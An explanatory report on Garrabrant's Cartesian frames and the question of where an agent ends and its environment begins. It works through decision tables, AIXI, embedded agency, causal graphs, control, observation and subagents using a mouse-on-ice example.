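# Cartesian frames and finite factored sets: where an agent ends and its environment begins

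## The boundary question and an example to test answers on

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are mathematical frameworks for describing how a world divides into parts. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the first in 2020 and the second in 2021. Both bear on the question of where an agent ends and its environment begins, which this report calls the boundary question. The agent is the part of a system that chooses, and the environment is everything else the result depends on. Theories of rational action usually leave it to whoever applies them to decide which part is which.

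The boundary between an agent and its environment seems clearer for a person playing chess against a computer than for a company. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) point out that a corporation can be described at different levels, as a single agent, as a sales department and a finance department, or as individuals such as a chief executive and a janitor. Each description puts the boundary in a different place, and none of them is mistaken. "Cartesian" alludes to René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. In this literature, it describes a model whose agent is separate from its environment in a similar way.

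### A fixed line

Since Leonard Savage's work of 1954, decision theorists have usually written a choice as a table. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a person deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. The rows are the acts open to her (go or stay). The columns are states of the world outside her control (the boat is seaworthy or it is not), exactly one of which is true. Each cell gives the outcome of one act in one state. Suppose living on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 200 for her, living on an unseaworthy one 20, and staying at home 100 either way, and she thinks the boat is 50% likely to be seaworthy. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome. Going has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110 and staying has 100, so she should go.

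The calculation can begin only once the table exists. Thoma makes this point about how finely to describe the states and outcomes, but it also applies to the boundary. Whoever drew the table put what the person controls in the rows and what she does not control in the columns, and so settled the boundary question before applying any theory of choice.

A table of this kind covers one choice. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that acts repeatedly, which he calls the cybernetic agent model. In cycle k, the agent's policy p computes an action from all the earlier actions and perceptions. The environment q receives the action and produces a perception, and then cycle k + 1 begins. Hutter models p and q as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes) that share two tapes. On one, p writes actions for q to read, and on the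 other, q writes perceptions for p to read. Each machine also has a private work tape. The agent and environment interact only through the shared tapes, and nothing q does can rewrite the program p.

Hutter notices that the definitions up to this point are symmetrical, so they still hold if the names of the two machines are swapped. He breaks the symmetry with reward. He splits each perception into an observation and a number, and the agent is the machine whose job is to make the sum of the numbers large. His reason is practical, because people will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the machine what is good, "not the other way round". So in this model the agent is the machine that somebody has decided to reward, and the arrangement of the parts does not show which machine that is.

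The best-known agent of this type is Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer could run. AIXI is designed to act in an unknown environment. It considers every program that would have produced its perceptions so far, weights each program of length ℓ by 2^−ℓ, so that shorter programs count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. This method handles uncertainty about the environment very generally, but it assumes that the boundary between agent and environment is known. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), a critique of AIXI, lists this clear distinction as the model's first strong assumption.

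### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain what is wrong with the assumption. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded".

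Four things change for Emmy. She has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an exact model of it. The usual Bayesian method of listing the possible worlds and striking out the refuted ones therefore fails, because the true world is not on her list. She can reason about herself and alter herself. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and her parts may end up working against one another. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these complications are connected. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, and copies make it unclear what her input and output channels are. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, whether the first one's decision controls one body or two depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

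Even the notion of an option becomes unclear. A table can include a row for an act that the agent does not take without causing any problem, but Emmy's decision is itself a fact about the world, which she may be able to work out. If she knows that she will not take act A, the probability of A is zero, and the probability of any result given A is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more surprising version, the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. Its program spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Suppose P has a proof. Then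 the agent finds it and takes the five. The first half of P is true because the five pays 5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable then P is true", it can prove P. So P has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five.

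Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by having the program take the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. This asymmetry decides which bill it takes. The example still shows why separation matters. The agent goes wrong because it treats its own act as a fact to deduce and cannot separate that act from the world in which it looks up the consequences.

One could try to repair AIXI by moving its actions into the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct way to do this, an agent called joint AIXI that predicts actions and perceptions together as a single sequence. They prove that it can fail even when the environment just returns each action as the next perception. For some sequence of actions, the probability that its model gives to the true perceptions shrinks to zero, while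 the corresponding probability for the original AIXI stays above a fixed positive number. This result is limited because an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment if its model's probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

The definition of joint AIXI still specifies which places in the sequence hold actions and which hold perceptions, and this matters more for the boundary question. Wyeth and Hutter mention a far more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape, but they suspect that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. An account of the boundary has to assume less than joint AIXI and more than Orseau and Ring's model.

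Garrabrant responded by keeping the boundary but dropping the assumption that there is only one. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in his series, he objects that traditional models treat agent and environment as primitives with a stable input-output relation, and that they divide the world into variables in only one way. A Cartesian frame is roughly a table like Thoma's whose entries are possible worlds, and other tables can fit the same set of worlds.

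### The mouse on the ice

Accounts of the boundary are easier to compare on a small example. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives one that is easy to compute by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

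Kenton and colleagues use three variables: the choice D, the position X and the utility U. The slip and the place of the cheese enter their model as chance. It is convenient to write these out as variables too, S for whether the mouse grips or slips and C for where the cheese is. Slipping has nothing to do with the cheese, so the probability of each combination is a product, for example 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 for a mouse that grips while the cheese is on the right. As a decision table:

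| | Grips, cheese right (0.675) | Grips, cheese left (0.075) | Slips, cheese right (0.225) | Slips, cheese left (0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting cheese is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese and knows these odds will choose right.

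### Products, partitions and independence

The Cartesian product of two sets is the set of all pairs with one element from each. The product of {left, right} and {grips, slips} has four members, and including the two possible places for the cheese gives eight triples. These are all the ways the mouse's world can turn out at this level of detail, and they form its world set.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a variable as a function whose domain is a set of worlds. D, for example, has the value "right" in four of the eight worlds and "left" in the other four. Without their labels, these two groups form a partition, a division of the set into parts that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The position X is also a partition. One of its parts contains the worlds in which the mouse ends up on the right, either because it chose right and gripped or because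 it chose left and slipped. Eight worlds can be split into two non-empty parts in 127 ways. D, S, C, X and U are five of them, and most of the others have no name in English.

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Slipping and the place of the cheese are independent. To test the choice D in the same way, an outside observer has to assign it probabilities, so suppose both options are equally likely. Then D and the utility U are dependent, because the chance of cheese is 0.7 after one choice and 0.3 after the other. But if the observer already knows that the mouse ended up on the right, the chance of cheese is 0.9 whichever side the mouse chose. If the mouse ended up on the left, the chance is 0.1, again for either choice. D and U are therefore conditionally independent given the position.

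### Causal graphs and interventions

In the lecture slides *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) lists three "conceptual parents" of the idea: Hutter's agent model, game theory, and computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Pearl's central device is the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. For the mouse, Kenton and colleagues draw D → X → U. Including the two sources of chance adds S → X and C → U.

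A causal graph implies certain independences, and d-separation is the rule for reading them off. Take a path between two variables, ignoring which way its arrows point, and a set Z of variables whose values the observer knows. According to the definition in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), Z blocks the path if either of these holds:

- the path contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C whose middle variable B is in Z;
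- the path contains a collider A → B ← C, and neither B nor anything downstream of B is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z.

The only path from choice to utility is the chain D → X → U, so knowing X blocks it, which agrees with the figures above. The mouse's graph has no fork, but it would have one if a cold night made the ice slicker and the mouse hungrier. Slick ice and hunger would then be correlated, but independent given how cold the night was. In a collider, observing the middle variable creates a dependence instead of removing one. Choice and slip meet in the collider D → X ← S, and they are independent while the position is unknown. An observer who learns only that the mouse chose left still gives a slip the probability 0.25. If the observer also learns that the mouse ended up on the right, the probability rises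 to 1.

*An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) calls d-separation a sufficient condition for independence, and the mouse example shows why it is not a necessary one. If the mouse is equally likely to choose left or right, it ends up on the right half the time whether it slips or not, so slip and position are independent even though there is an arrow between them. This independence depends on the even odds. If the mouse chooses right with probability 0.6, it ends up on the right with probability 0.6 when it grips and 0.4 when it slips.

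An intervention sets a variable by overriding its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. If a hand lifts the mouse and puts it on the right-hand square, the mouse's position tells the observer nothing about its choice, and the probability that it chose right stays at 0.5. If the observer had only seen the mouse arrive on the right, that probability would have risen to 0.75. One can also intervene on how a variable responds to its causes. Kenton and colleagues imagine moving the cheese so that it lies on the right with probability 0.1. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is then 0.3 if it chooses right and 0.7 if it chooses left. Their test for agents is based on whether the mouse changes its habits in response.

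### Four questions for every proposal

The mouse looks like an easy case, since the story already mentions a mouse that chooses. The difficulty appears when one removes the story and keeps the structure. These are the questions to put to each proposal:

1. What must the modeller supply beforehand? It could be a bare set of eight worlds, a list of variables, a finished graph, the means to run experiments, or a film of the mouse.
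2. What does the method produce from it? A line around one part of the system is one possibility. A whole family of lines, or a list of variables with no agent among them, would be a different kind of result.
3. What sets an agent apart from any other part? In the graph, D and S occupy the same position: each has an arrow into X and no causes of its own. The arrows do not show that one is a decision and the other bad luck.
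4. Is the answer unique? The drawing by Kenton and colleagues puts the decision on one side and the mouse's position on the other, with the ice. A biologist might well count the body as part of the mouse, and then X belongs with D. Two careful people could apply the same method and draw different boundaries, in which case one would like to know whether the method gives any ground for preferring one of them.

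## Cartesian frames: a table of options and outcomes

Garrabrant and colleagues define a Cartesian frame over a set W, usually a set of possible worlds, as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of states the environment can be in, and the dot is a function that takes an option a and a state e and gives a member of W, written a · e. The definition has no other conditions, so A and E can be infinite, different pairs (a, e) can lead to the same world, and W can contain worlds that no pair leads to. If A and E are finite, the frame can be written as a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each state and a world in each cell.

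The eight worlds of the previous section recorded the mouse's choice, the slip and the side of the cheese. A coarser description with four worlds is enough here. It records only where the mouse ends up and where the cheese is, in that order, so RL is the world with the mouse on the right and the cheese on the left. The mouse's frame is then:

| | Grips, cheese right | Grips, cheese left | Slips, cheese right | Slips, cheese left |
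|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses right | RR | RL | LR | LL |
| Chooses left | LR | LL | RR | RL |

This table has no probabilities or utilities. Garrabrant writes in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that the theory is about what an agent could do, and that one might later add utilities and facts about what the agent actually does. Each row is a way the agent can choose to be, which may be a whole plan, and he avoids calling it an action. A world may be a whole history.

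### Control

Most models of agents single out certain events as the agent's outputs. Garrabrant looks instead at every fact about the world that the agent can force to be true or false. One then does not have to settle whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. An event is a set S of worlds, and it can stand in three relations to an agent:

- S is ensurable if there is an option a such that a · e is in S for every state e. Some row of the table then lies entirely inside S.
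- S is preventable if there is an option a such that a · e is outside S for every state e. Some row then lies entirely outside S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

Both of the mouse's rows contain all four worlds, so the only event it can ensure is the whole set W, which happens anyway, and the only event it can prevent is the empty one. It controls nothing, not even its own position, because whichever side it chooses, it slips and ends up on the other side in the same two columns.

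The definition is strict because an option has to work in every column, even the unlikely ones. In Garrabrant's example, a person who chooses whether to carry an umbrella, in rain or in sun, controls whether she has it. Suppose the table also has a third column, in which a meteor hits the earth before she is born. Every row has the same entry in that column, so she can no longer prevent anything that includes the meteor or ensure anything that excludes it, and she controls nothing. She can still ensure that she carries an umbrella if there is no meteor.

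An operation called assuming deals with such cases by deleting columns. Assuming that the mouse does not slip leaves only the first two columns. The row for choosing right then contains RR and RL, and the row for choosing left contains LR and LL, so the mouse controls its position. It still does not control whether it gets the cheese, since either choice fails if the cheese is on the other side. Deleting columns or adding rows never takes control away from an agent.

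Control also depends on how much detail the worlds include. In the set of eight worlds, the mouse on the ice does control one thing, its choice of direction. The four worlds do not include that choice, so the mouse does not have this control over them.

### Observation

Frames have no sense organs or signals. For Garrabrant, an agent observes an event if it can make its choice depend on whether the event happens. In exact terms, the agent observes S if for any two options a₀ and a₁ in A there is an option a in A such that, for every state e:

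- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

The option a amounts to the policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁".

Let S be the event that the cheese is on the right. The mouse observes S only if it has an option that matches choosing right when the cheese is on the right and matches choosing left when the cheese is on the left. That row would be RR, LL, LR, RL. The table does not contain it, so the mouse does not observe which side the cheese is on.

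Now let the mouse smell the cheese before it chooses. It can still go right or left regardless, but it can also go towards the smell or away from it:

| | Grips, cheese right | Grips, cheese left | Slips, cheese right | Slips, cheese left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | RR | RL | LR | LL |
| Always left | LR | LL | RR | RL |
| Towards the cheese | RR | LL | LR | RL |
| Away from the cheese | LR | RL | RR | LL |

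With these four rows, the mouse can pair any action for when the cheese is on the right with any action for when it is on the left, so the side of the cheese is now observable. The mouse still controls nothing, because every row contains all four worlds. If the mouse never slips, however, going towards the cheese leads only to RR and LL, and going away from it leads only to LR and RL. A mouse that can smell then controls whether it eats as well as where it ends up.

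No row in the table is more basic than the others. We can treat "right" and "left" as the mouse's real options and the other two rows as policies built from them. We can equally start with "match the cheese" and "avoid the cheese", and then "always right" is a policy that depends on the smell. Garrabrant discusses the temptation to prefer the first reading in a version of the umbrella example where the person sees the weather first.

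Rohin Shah, who summarised Garrabrant's series in his *Alignment Newsletter*, points out that this notion of observation is all or nothing. If a single conditional policy is missing, the agent does not observe the event. A mouse that can follow the smell of cheese but cannot choose to walk away from it has only the first three rows. By this definition, it does not observe where the cheese is, even though it obviously detects something.

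### Why no event is both

If the environment has at least one state, no event is both controllable and observable. Suppose S is controllable. Then the agent has an option p whose row lies entirely outside S and an option q whose row lies entirely inside S. Suppose S is also observable. Then the agent has an option a for the policy "if S, do p; otherwise, do q". Take any state e of the environment. If a · e is in S, it equals p · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it equals q · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so the agent has no such option and S is not observable.

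An agent that could both observe and control whether S happens could choose to make S happen exactly when it observes that S doesn't. Shah compares this impossible policy to the sentence "this sentence is false".

The proof uses the state e, so E must not be empty. In a table with rows but no columns, every condition of the form "for every state e" holds trivially, so every event is both controllable and observable. An empty A causes no problem, because an agent with no options cannot ensure anything.

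The same argument gives a stronger result, which Garrabrant proves first. If an event is observable, each column lies entirely inside it or entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether the event happens. Suppose the mouse that smells gains a fifth option, to nudge the cheese from the right-hand square to the left. The column "grips, cheese right" now contains worlds with the cheese on either side, so the side of the cheese is no longer observable. An agent can therefore lose the ability to observe an event by gaining an option, although it cannot lose control over an event that way.

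The converse of this result is false. In the first table, where the mouse has no sense of smell, every column fixes which side the cheese is on, but the mouse does not observe this because it lacks the conditional policies.

In a Cartesian frame, observing an event only means being able to condition one's choice on it. An agent with only one option therefore observes every event, because any conditional policy it could build is that same option. Now suppose the mouse, the ice and the cheese together count as one agent facing an environment with a single state. This agent can pick any of the four worlds, so it controls every event except the empty one and the whole set, and it observes only those two. Garrabrant admits that it sounds strange to call a powerless bystander all-seeing and an all-powerful agent blind. The strangeness comes from the ordinary sense of "observe", which involves looking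 at something.

The result also suggests an order in time, because whatever an agent can observe must already be settled when the agent exercises its control. But a single frame does not represent time, and Garrabrant derives a time order only by comparing several frames.

### Comparing frames

Frames over the same world set can be compared with a morphism, a kind of translation from one table to another. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be two frames over W. A morphism from C to D consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F to E, such that

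a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g translates options forwards, from C to D, while h translates states of the environment backwards, from D to C. Suppose the agent of C picks option a and the environment of D is in state f. One can find the outcome by translating f into a state of C and using the table for C, or by translating a into an option of D and using the table for D. The equation guarantees that both methods give the same outcome.

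Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. The entries are numbers for how much she likes each result:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a country road that is fast and pretty in any weather, which adds a row with the entries 6, 6, 6. A morphism from the old table to the new one sends seaside, highway and each kind of weather to themselves, and the entries agree everywhere. There is no morphism in the opposite direction, because it would have to send the country road to a row of the old table, and none of those rows contains a 6.

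Garrabrant's second post, *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), interprets a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. D's agent can ensure anything that C's agent can. If every entry in the row for a is in S, then so is every entry in the row for g(a), because each entry g(a) ⋆ f equals a · h(f), which is in the row for a.

In this sense a mouse that can smell is at least as strong as one that cannot, and a mouse that never slips is at least as strong as one that does. But if one mouse smells and slips and a second does neither, neither mouse is at least as strong as the other. Each row of the first mouse's table contains all four worlds and each row of the second's contains two, so no morphism leads from the second to the first. Trying the possible translations shows that none leads from the first to the second either. In general, Garrabrant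 knows of no fast way to tell whether a morphism exists between two frames. He conjectures that the problem is NP-complete, which would mean that there probably isn't one.

An agent can also count as "stronger" either because it has more options or because its environment has fewer possible states. Suppose a bell rings only if the agent and the environment both press a button. In a second frame, the agent has one option, the environment has one state, and the bell stays silent. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* has a pair of tables of this form, with morphisms in both directions, so each agent is at least as strong as the other. They are still in clearly different situations, because the first agent has more options and the second faces an environment that is in effect guaranteed not to press.

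So morphisms in both directions are not enough to make two frames equivalent, and Garrabrant and colleagues use a stricter standard. Two rows are duplicates if they have the same entry in every column, and two columns are duplicates if they have the same entry in every row. Merging all duplicates gives the frame's biextensional collapse. Duplicate rows are merged because two acts with the same result in every state are the same act for the agent. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are identical apart from the labels.

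The mouse's first table has no duplicates, but it acquires some if the worlds become coarser. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether the mouse eats, and replace RR and LL by 1, and RL and LR by 0. The column "grips, cheese right" now has the entries 1 and 0, and so does "slips, cheese left". The other two columns both have the entries 0 and 1. The collapse has only two columns:

| | Going right pays | Going left pays |
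|---|---|---|
| Chooses right | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses left | 0 | 1 |

The ice and the cheese no longer appear as separate things. Up to equivalence, an environment is only a list of the ways the results can depend on the agent's choice, and an agent is only a list of the ways they can depend on the environment. A frame can therefore distinguish the mouse's side from the other side, but it does not contain the mouse's body or the surface of the ice as objects with boundaries.

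Mathematicians already knew frames as Chu spaces, which generalise matrices, algebras and partially ordered sets. The frames over a given W, together with their morphisms, form a category, a system of objects and arrows in which one can chain arrows together. Garrabrant takes many of his operations on frames from the study of Chu spaces and from linear logic, a closely related branch of logic. He adds the interpretation in terms of agents and the resulting questions about control and observation. The theorems about Chu spaces hold for any table, whether or not its rows represent choices.

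### Turning the table on its side

Swapping the rows and columns of a frame always gives another frame, called its dual. For the mouse without a sense of smell, the dual is:

| | Mouse chooses right | Mouse chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Grips, cheese right | RR | LR |
| Grips, cheese left | RL | LL |
| Slips, cheese right | LR | RR |
| Slips, cheese left | LL | RL |

The ice and the cheese are now formally the agent, and the mouse is the environment. The row "grips, cheese right" ensures that the cheese is on the right, and the row "grips, cheese left" prevents it. So the ice and the cheese control which side the cheese is on, while the mouse controlled nothing in the original table. Someone who picked the agent by its power over the world would pick the ice and the cheese.

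Hutter's pair of machines has the same symmetry between agent and environment, and he used a reward to distinguish the agent. A frame doesn't include a reward, and although one can assign utilities to the worlds, one can just as easily assign a second set for the environment. The table then becomes an ordinary two-player game.

Garrabrant recognizes that the swap is peculiar, and remarks in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* that "possible" may mean different things for agents and environments. The mouse could go left in the sense that it is free to, while the cheese could be on the left in the sense that the mouse does not know where the cheese is. Transposing the table turns the mouse's uncertainty about the cheese into the cheese's freedom, without affecting the mathematics. Any reason for thinking that only one of the two tables shows a real agent must therefore come from outside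 the formalism.

Observation does not settle which side of a table is the agent, because the modeller decides which rows to write down, and no test applied to the finished table can check that decision. Suppose we call a side an agent if it observes something other than the empty event and the whole set. In the table with smell, the mouse passes because it observes the side of the cheese. In the dual of that table, the ice and the cheese fail because every column contains all four worlds. But a rock also passes, since it has only one option and therefore observes everything. Requiring at least two different options excludes the rock, but the ice can still pass if the modeller gives it different rows. Suppose the worlds also record which way the mouse chose, and the ice has four rows: always grip, always slip, grip only if the mouse chooses right, and grip only if it chooses left. The ice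 then observes the mouse's choice. Real ice does not work like this, but the definition of a frame allows these rows.

A Cartesian frame therefore describes an agent that someone has already chosen, rather than identifying one. Shah warns readers not to expect a result that shows how to find agents inside a neural network. He values frames because they let us compare different ways of drawing the boundary between agent and environment. The symmetry doesn't interfere with this comparison, because the original table and its dual are both legitimate frames over the same worlds, and the theory can relate them to frames that put the boundary elsewhere.

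### Choice as a starting point

Shah gives a deliberately unnatural example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if sunlight is trapped and the ice melts, neutral if only one of these happens, and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral by trapping sunlight, and it can prevent the world from being hot by not trapping sunlight. It controls nothing, but it can do more than the mouse on the ice, which could not ensure or prevent anything of interest.

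The example illustrates a limit that Shah sees in the approach. A frame models what agency looks like "from the inside", in Shah's words. It takes choice as fundamental, so it does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. Suppose that the mouse's brain, the ice and the cheese all follow such laws from a fixed starting point, and that the outcome is RR. Physics then determines only one cell of the table. To fill the other seven, somebody has to say what would have happened in cases that do not occur, such as the mouse choosing left. Emmy, the embedded agent of the previous section, had the same difficulty with her own options. The frame does not solve it, because all the cells must be filled before there is a frame.

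*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* openly treats an agent's ability to "freely choose" between options as one of the theory's basic notions. Garrabrant's defence is that a frame adds a first-person perspective to a set of possible worlds described from nobody's point of view, without claiming to say what the world is fundamentally made of. He wants to treat the separation of agent and environment as a high-level approximation with known limits. Decision theory also starts from a given set of acts, and frames at least make those acts an object of study.

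He also suggests how choice might fit into a physical world. He pictures the world as one enormous static object. Looking closely at part of it, we may find that we can compute the state of one thing from the state of another, whatever the rest of the world is like. That part then behaves like a function with several possible inputs, and an agent's choice, with a definite result for each option, would be a special case. Which parts look like functions can change with the level of description.

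This answers the complaint that frames assume something unphysical, but it does not show how to get a frame from physics. Function-like parts are everywhere in the physical world. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on the temperature, and the mouse's position depends on the ice as much as on the mouse. Garrabrant would still need a rule for which of these dependences count as choices. Shah's objection therefore still identifies a limit on what frames can be used for, although it does not show an error in the theory.

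### Missing probabilities

The mouse slips a quarter of the time, but its table would be the same if it slipped only once in a million steps, and it would still control nothing. The table also doesn't show how much a sense of smell helps on the ice. With the odds from the previous section, a mouse that always goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.7. One that goes towards the smell succeeds whenever it grips, so its probability is 0.75, but neither mouse can ensure that it gets the cheese.

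The obvious remedy is to give each column a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues name this as future work, since it would let us say within the framework that an agent maximises expected utility. Part of the extension looks easy, because when duplicate columns merge, their probabilities add. In the collapsed table above, "going right pays" therefore gets 0.7. In the dual, where rows and columns swap, the probabilities belong to the rows and describe an agent that picks its options at random. Garrabrant remarks on this exchange of uncertainty for mixed strategies (game theory's term for such random choices) in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*. Putting probabilities on only one side would break the symmetry between agent and environment, but the modeller would again decide which side gets them.

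In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong related frames to his generalised models, which include probabilities from the start. A generalised model consists of a set of features, a set of worlds described by those features, and a probability distribution that may be only partly specified. A partly specified distribution suits the mouse example because it can give the mouse a 0.75 chance of ending up on the right if it chooses right, without giving any probability to the choice itself.

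*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) weakens the notion of control instead. To describe worlds with many agents, such as the characters that a language model simulates, it replaces the two-dimensional table with an array that has one dimension for each agent. An event is manageable for an agent if the agent has an option that, given how the other agents behave, makes the event true with probability at least θ in every state of the environment. The modeller picks θ.

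To apply this to the mouse, we can treat the ice as a second agent that lets the mouse grip with probability 0.75, leaving only the cheese in the environment. For any threshold up to 0.75, the mouse can manage to be on the right and can manage to be on the left. Without a sense of smell, it can manage to eat only if the threshold is 0.25 or lower, because the cheese may be on the side it didn't pick, and then it reaches the cheese only by slipping. With a sense of smell, it can manage to eat at any threshold up to 0.75. These results are much closer to common sense than those of the plain table, but they depend on treating the ice as an agent. If the ice is part of the environment, the mouse's option must also reach the threshold in the states where the mouse slips, so for any threshold above zero the mouse can again manage neither to be on a particular side nor to eat.

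## Cartesian frames: moving the boundary and dividing the agent

In its original table, the mouse on the ice controls nothing, because slipping is something the environment does to it. Suppose we count the ice as part of the agent instead. Each option of this larger agent is a pair, a direction together with a grip or a slip, and only the side of the cheese is left in the environment:

| | Cheese right | Cheese left |
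|---|---|---|
| Chooses right, grips | RR | RL |
| Chooses right, slips | LR | LL |
| Chooses left, grips | LR | LL |
| Chooses left, slips | RR | RL |

Choosing right and gripping has the same results as choosing left and slipping, and choosing right and slipping has the same results as choosing left and gripping. Merging these duplicates leaves two options, ending up on the right and ending up on the left, so the larger agent controls the mouse's position. Each combination of direction, slip and cheese leads to the same world as before, and only the line between rows and columns has moved. What an agent controls therefore depends on where the modeller draws that line.

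Garrabrant's theory of subagents describes how the two tables are related. The mouse is part of the larger agent in the way that a football player is part of a team.

### Acting through a larger agent

The easiest definition to picture starts with a small game inside the team. Let D be the team's frame, with options V, environment E and outcome function ·. Let M be a frame whose "worlds" are the team's options, so each cell of M contains a member of V. M's agent B is the player, and its environment F is the rest of the team. If the player picks b and the rest of the team does f, the team ends up with the option b ⋆ f.

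In the player's own frame, the player still picks b but faces both the rest of the team and the team's environment, so the columns are pairs (f, e). The outcome is (b ⋆ f) · e. A frame C is a subagent of D if some game M produces C in this way, up to biextensional equivalence. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the currying definition, after the practice of turning a function of several arguments into one that returns another function.

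For the mouse and the ice, M is:

| | Grips | Slips |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses right | Ends up right | Ends up left |
| Chooses left | Ends up left | Ends up right |

If we look up "ends up right" and "ends up left" in the larger agent's table for each side of the cheese, we recover the mouse's original four-column table.

Subagents also have a categorical definition, which uses only morphisms. Let ⊥ be the frame whose agent can pick any world and whose environment has a single state. A morphism from C to ⊥ corresponds to one column of C, because fixing a state e turns each option a into the world a · e. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is a morphism from C to D followed by a morphism from D to ⊥. This means that for each state of C's environment, we can find the results of C's options by translating them into options of D and looking those up in a column of D. For example,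 when the mouse slips and the cheese is on the right, "chooses right" translates into "ends up left", and the larger agent's column for cheese on the right gives LR.

This definition is short, but its connection to teams is hard to see. Garrabrant said in an interview with Filan (2021), *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that he used the two definitions to support each other. The categorical one is so simple that it probably captures something natural, and its equivalence to the other, which Garrabrant and colleagues prove, shows that it captures something people care about.

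Every frame is a subagent of itself, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. But a larger agent can also be a subagent of a smaller one. In an example of Garrabrant's, Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob choose. Alice and Bob together can choose cake or pie, and Alice is a subagent of this pair. If Alice promises not to delegate, her only options are also cake and pie, and her table collapses to the same one as the pair's. The pair is therefore also a subagent of the original Alice. Yet the two frames are not equivalent, because the original Alice has a third option whose result depends on Bob.

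### Fewer options or a share in them

Making a promise, as Alice does, and belonging to a team are two different ways to be a subagent. Garrabrant treats them as cases of one concept but also defines each separately.

An additive subagent is the same agent with fewer options. Up to equivalence, its table is the larger agent's table with some rows deleted. The driver who knew only the seaside road and the highway is an additive subagent of the driver who has also discovered the country road. If the later driver promises never to take the country road, she becomes the same subagent. The mouse without a sense of smell is an additive subagent of the mouse with one, since both rows of its table also appear in the table of the mouse that can smell.

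A multiplicative subagent is one member of a team. C is a multiplicative subagent of D if there are three sets X, Y and Z and a function f from triples (x, y, z) to worlds such that, up to equivalence:

- C has the rows X and the columns Y × Z;
- D has the rows X × Y and the columns Z.

For the mouse, X is the direction, Y is the slip, and Z is the side the cheese is on. Both tables contain the values of the same function, but Y has moved across the boundary between agent and environment.

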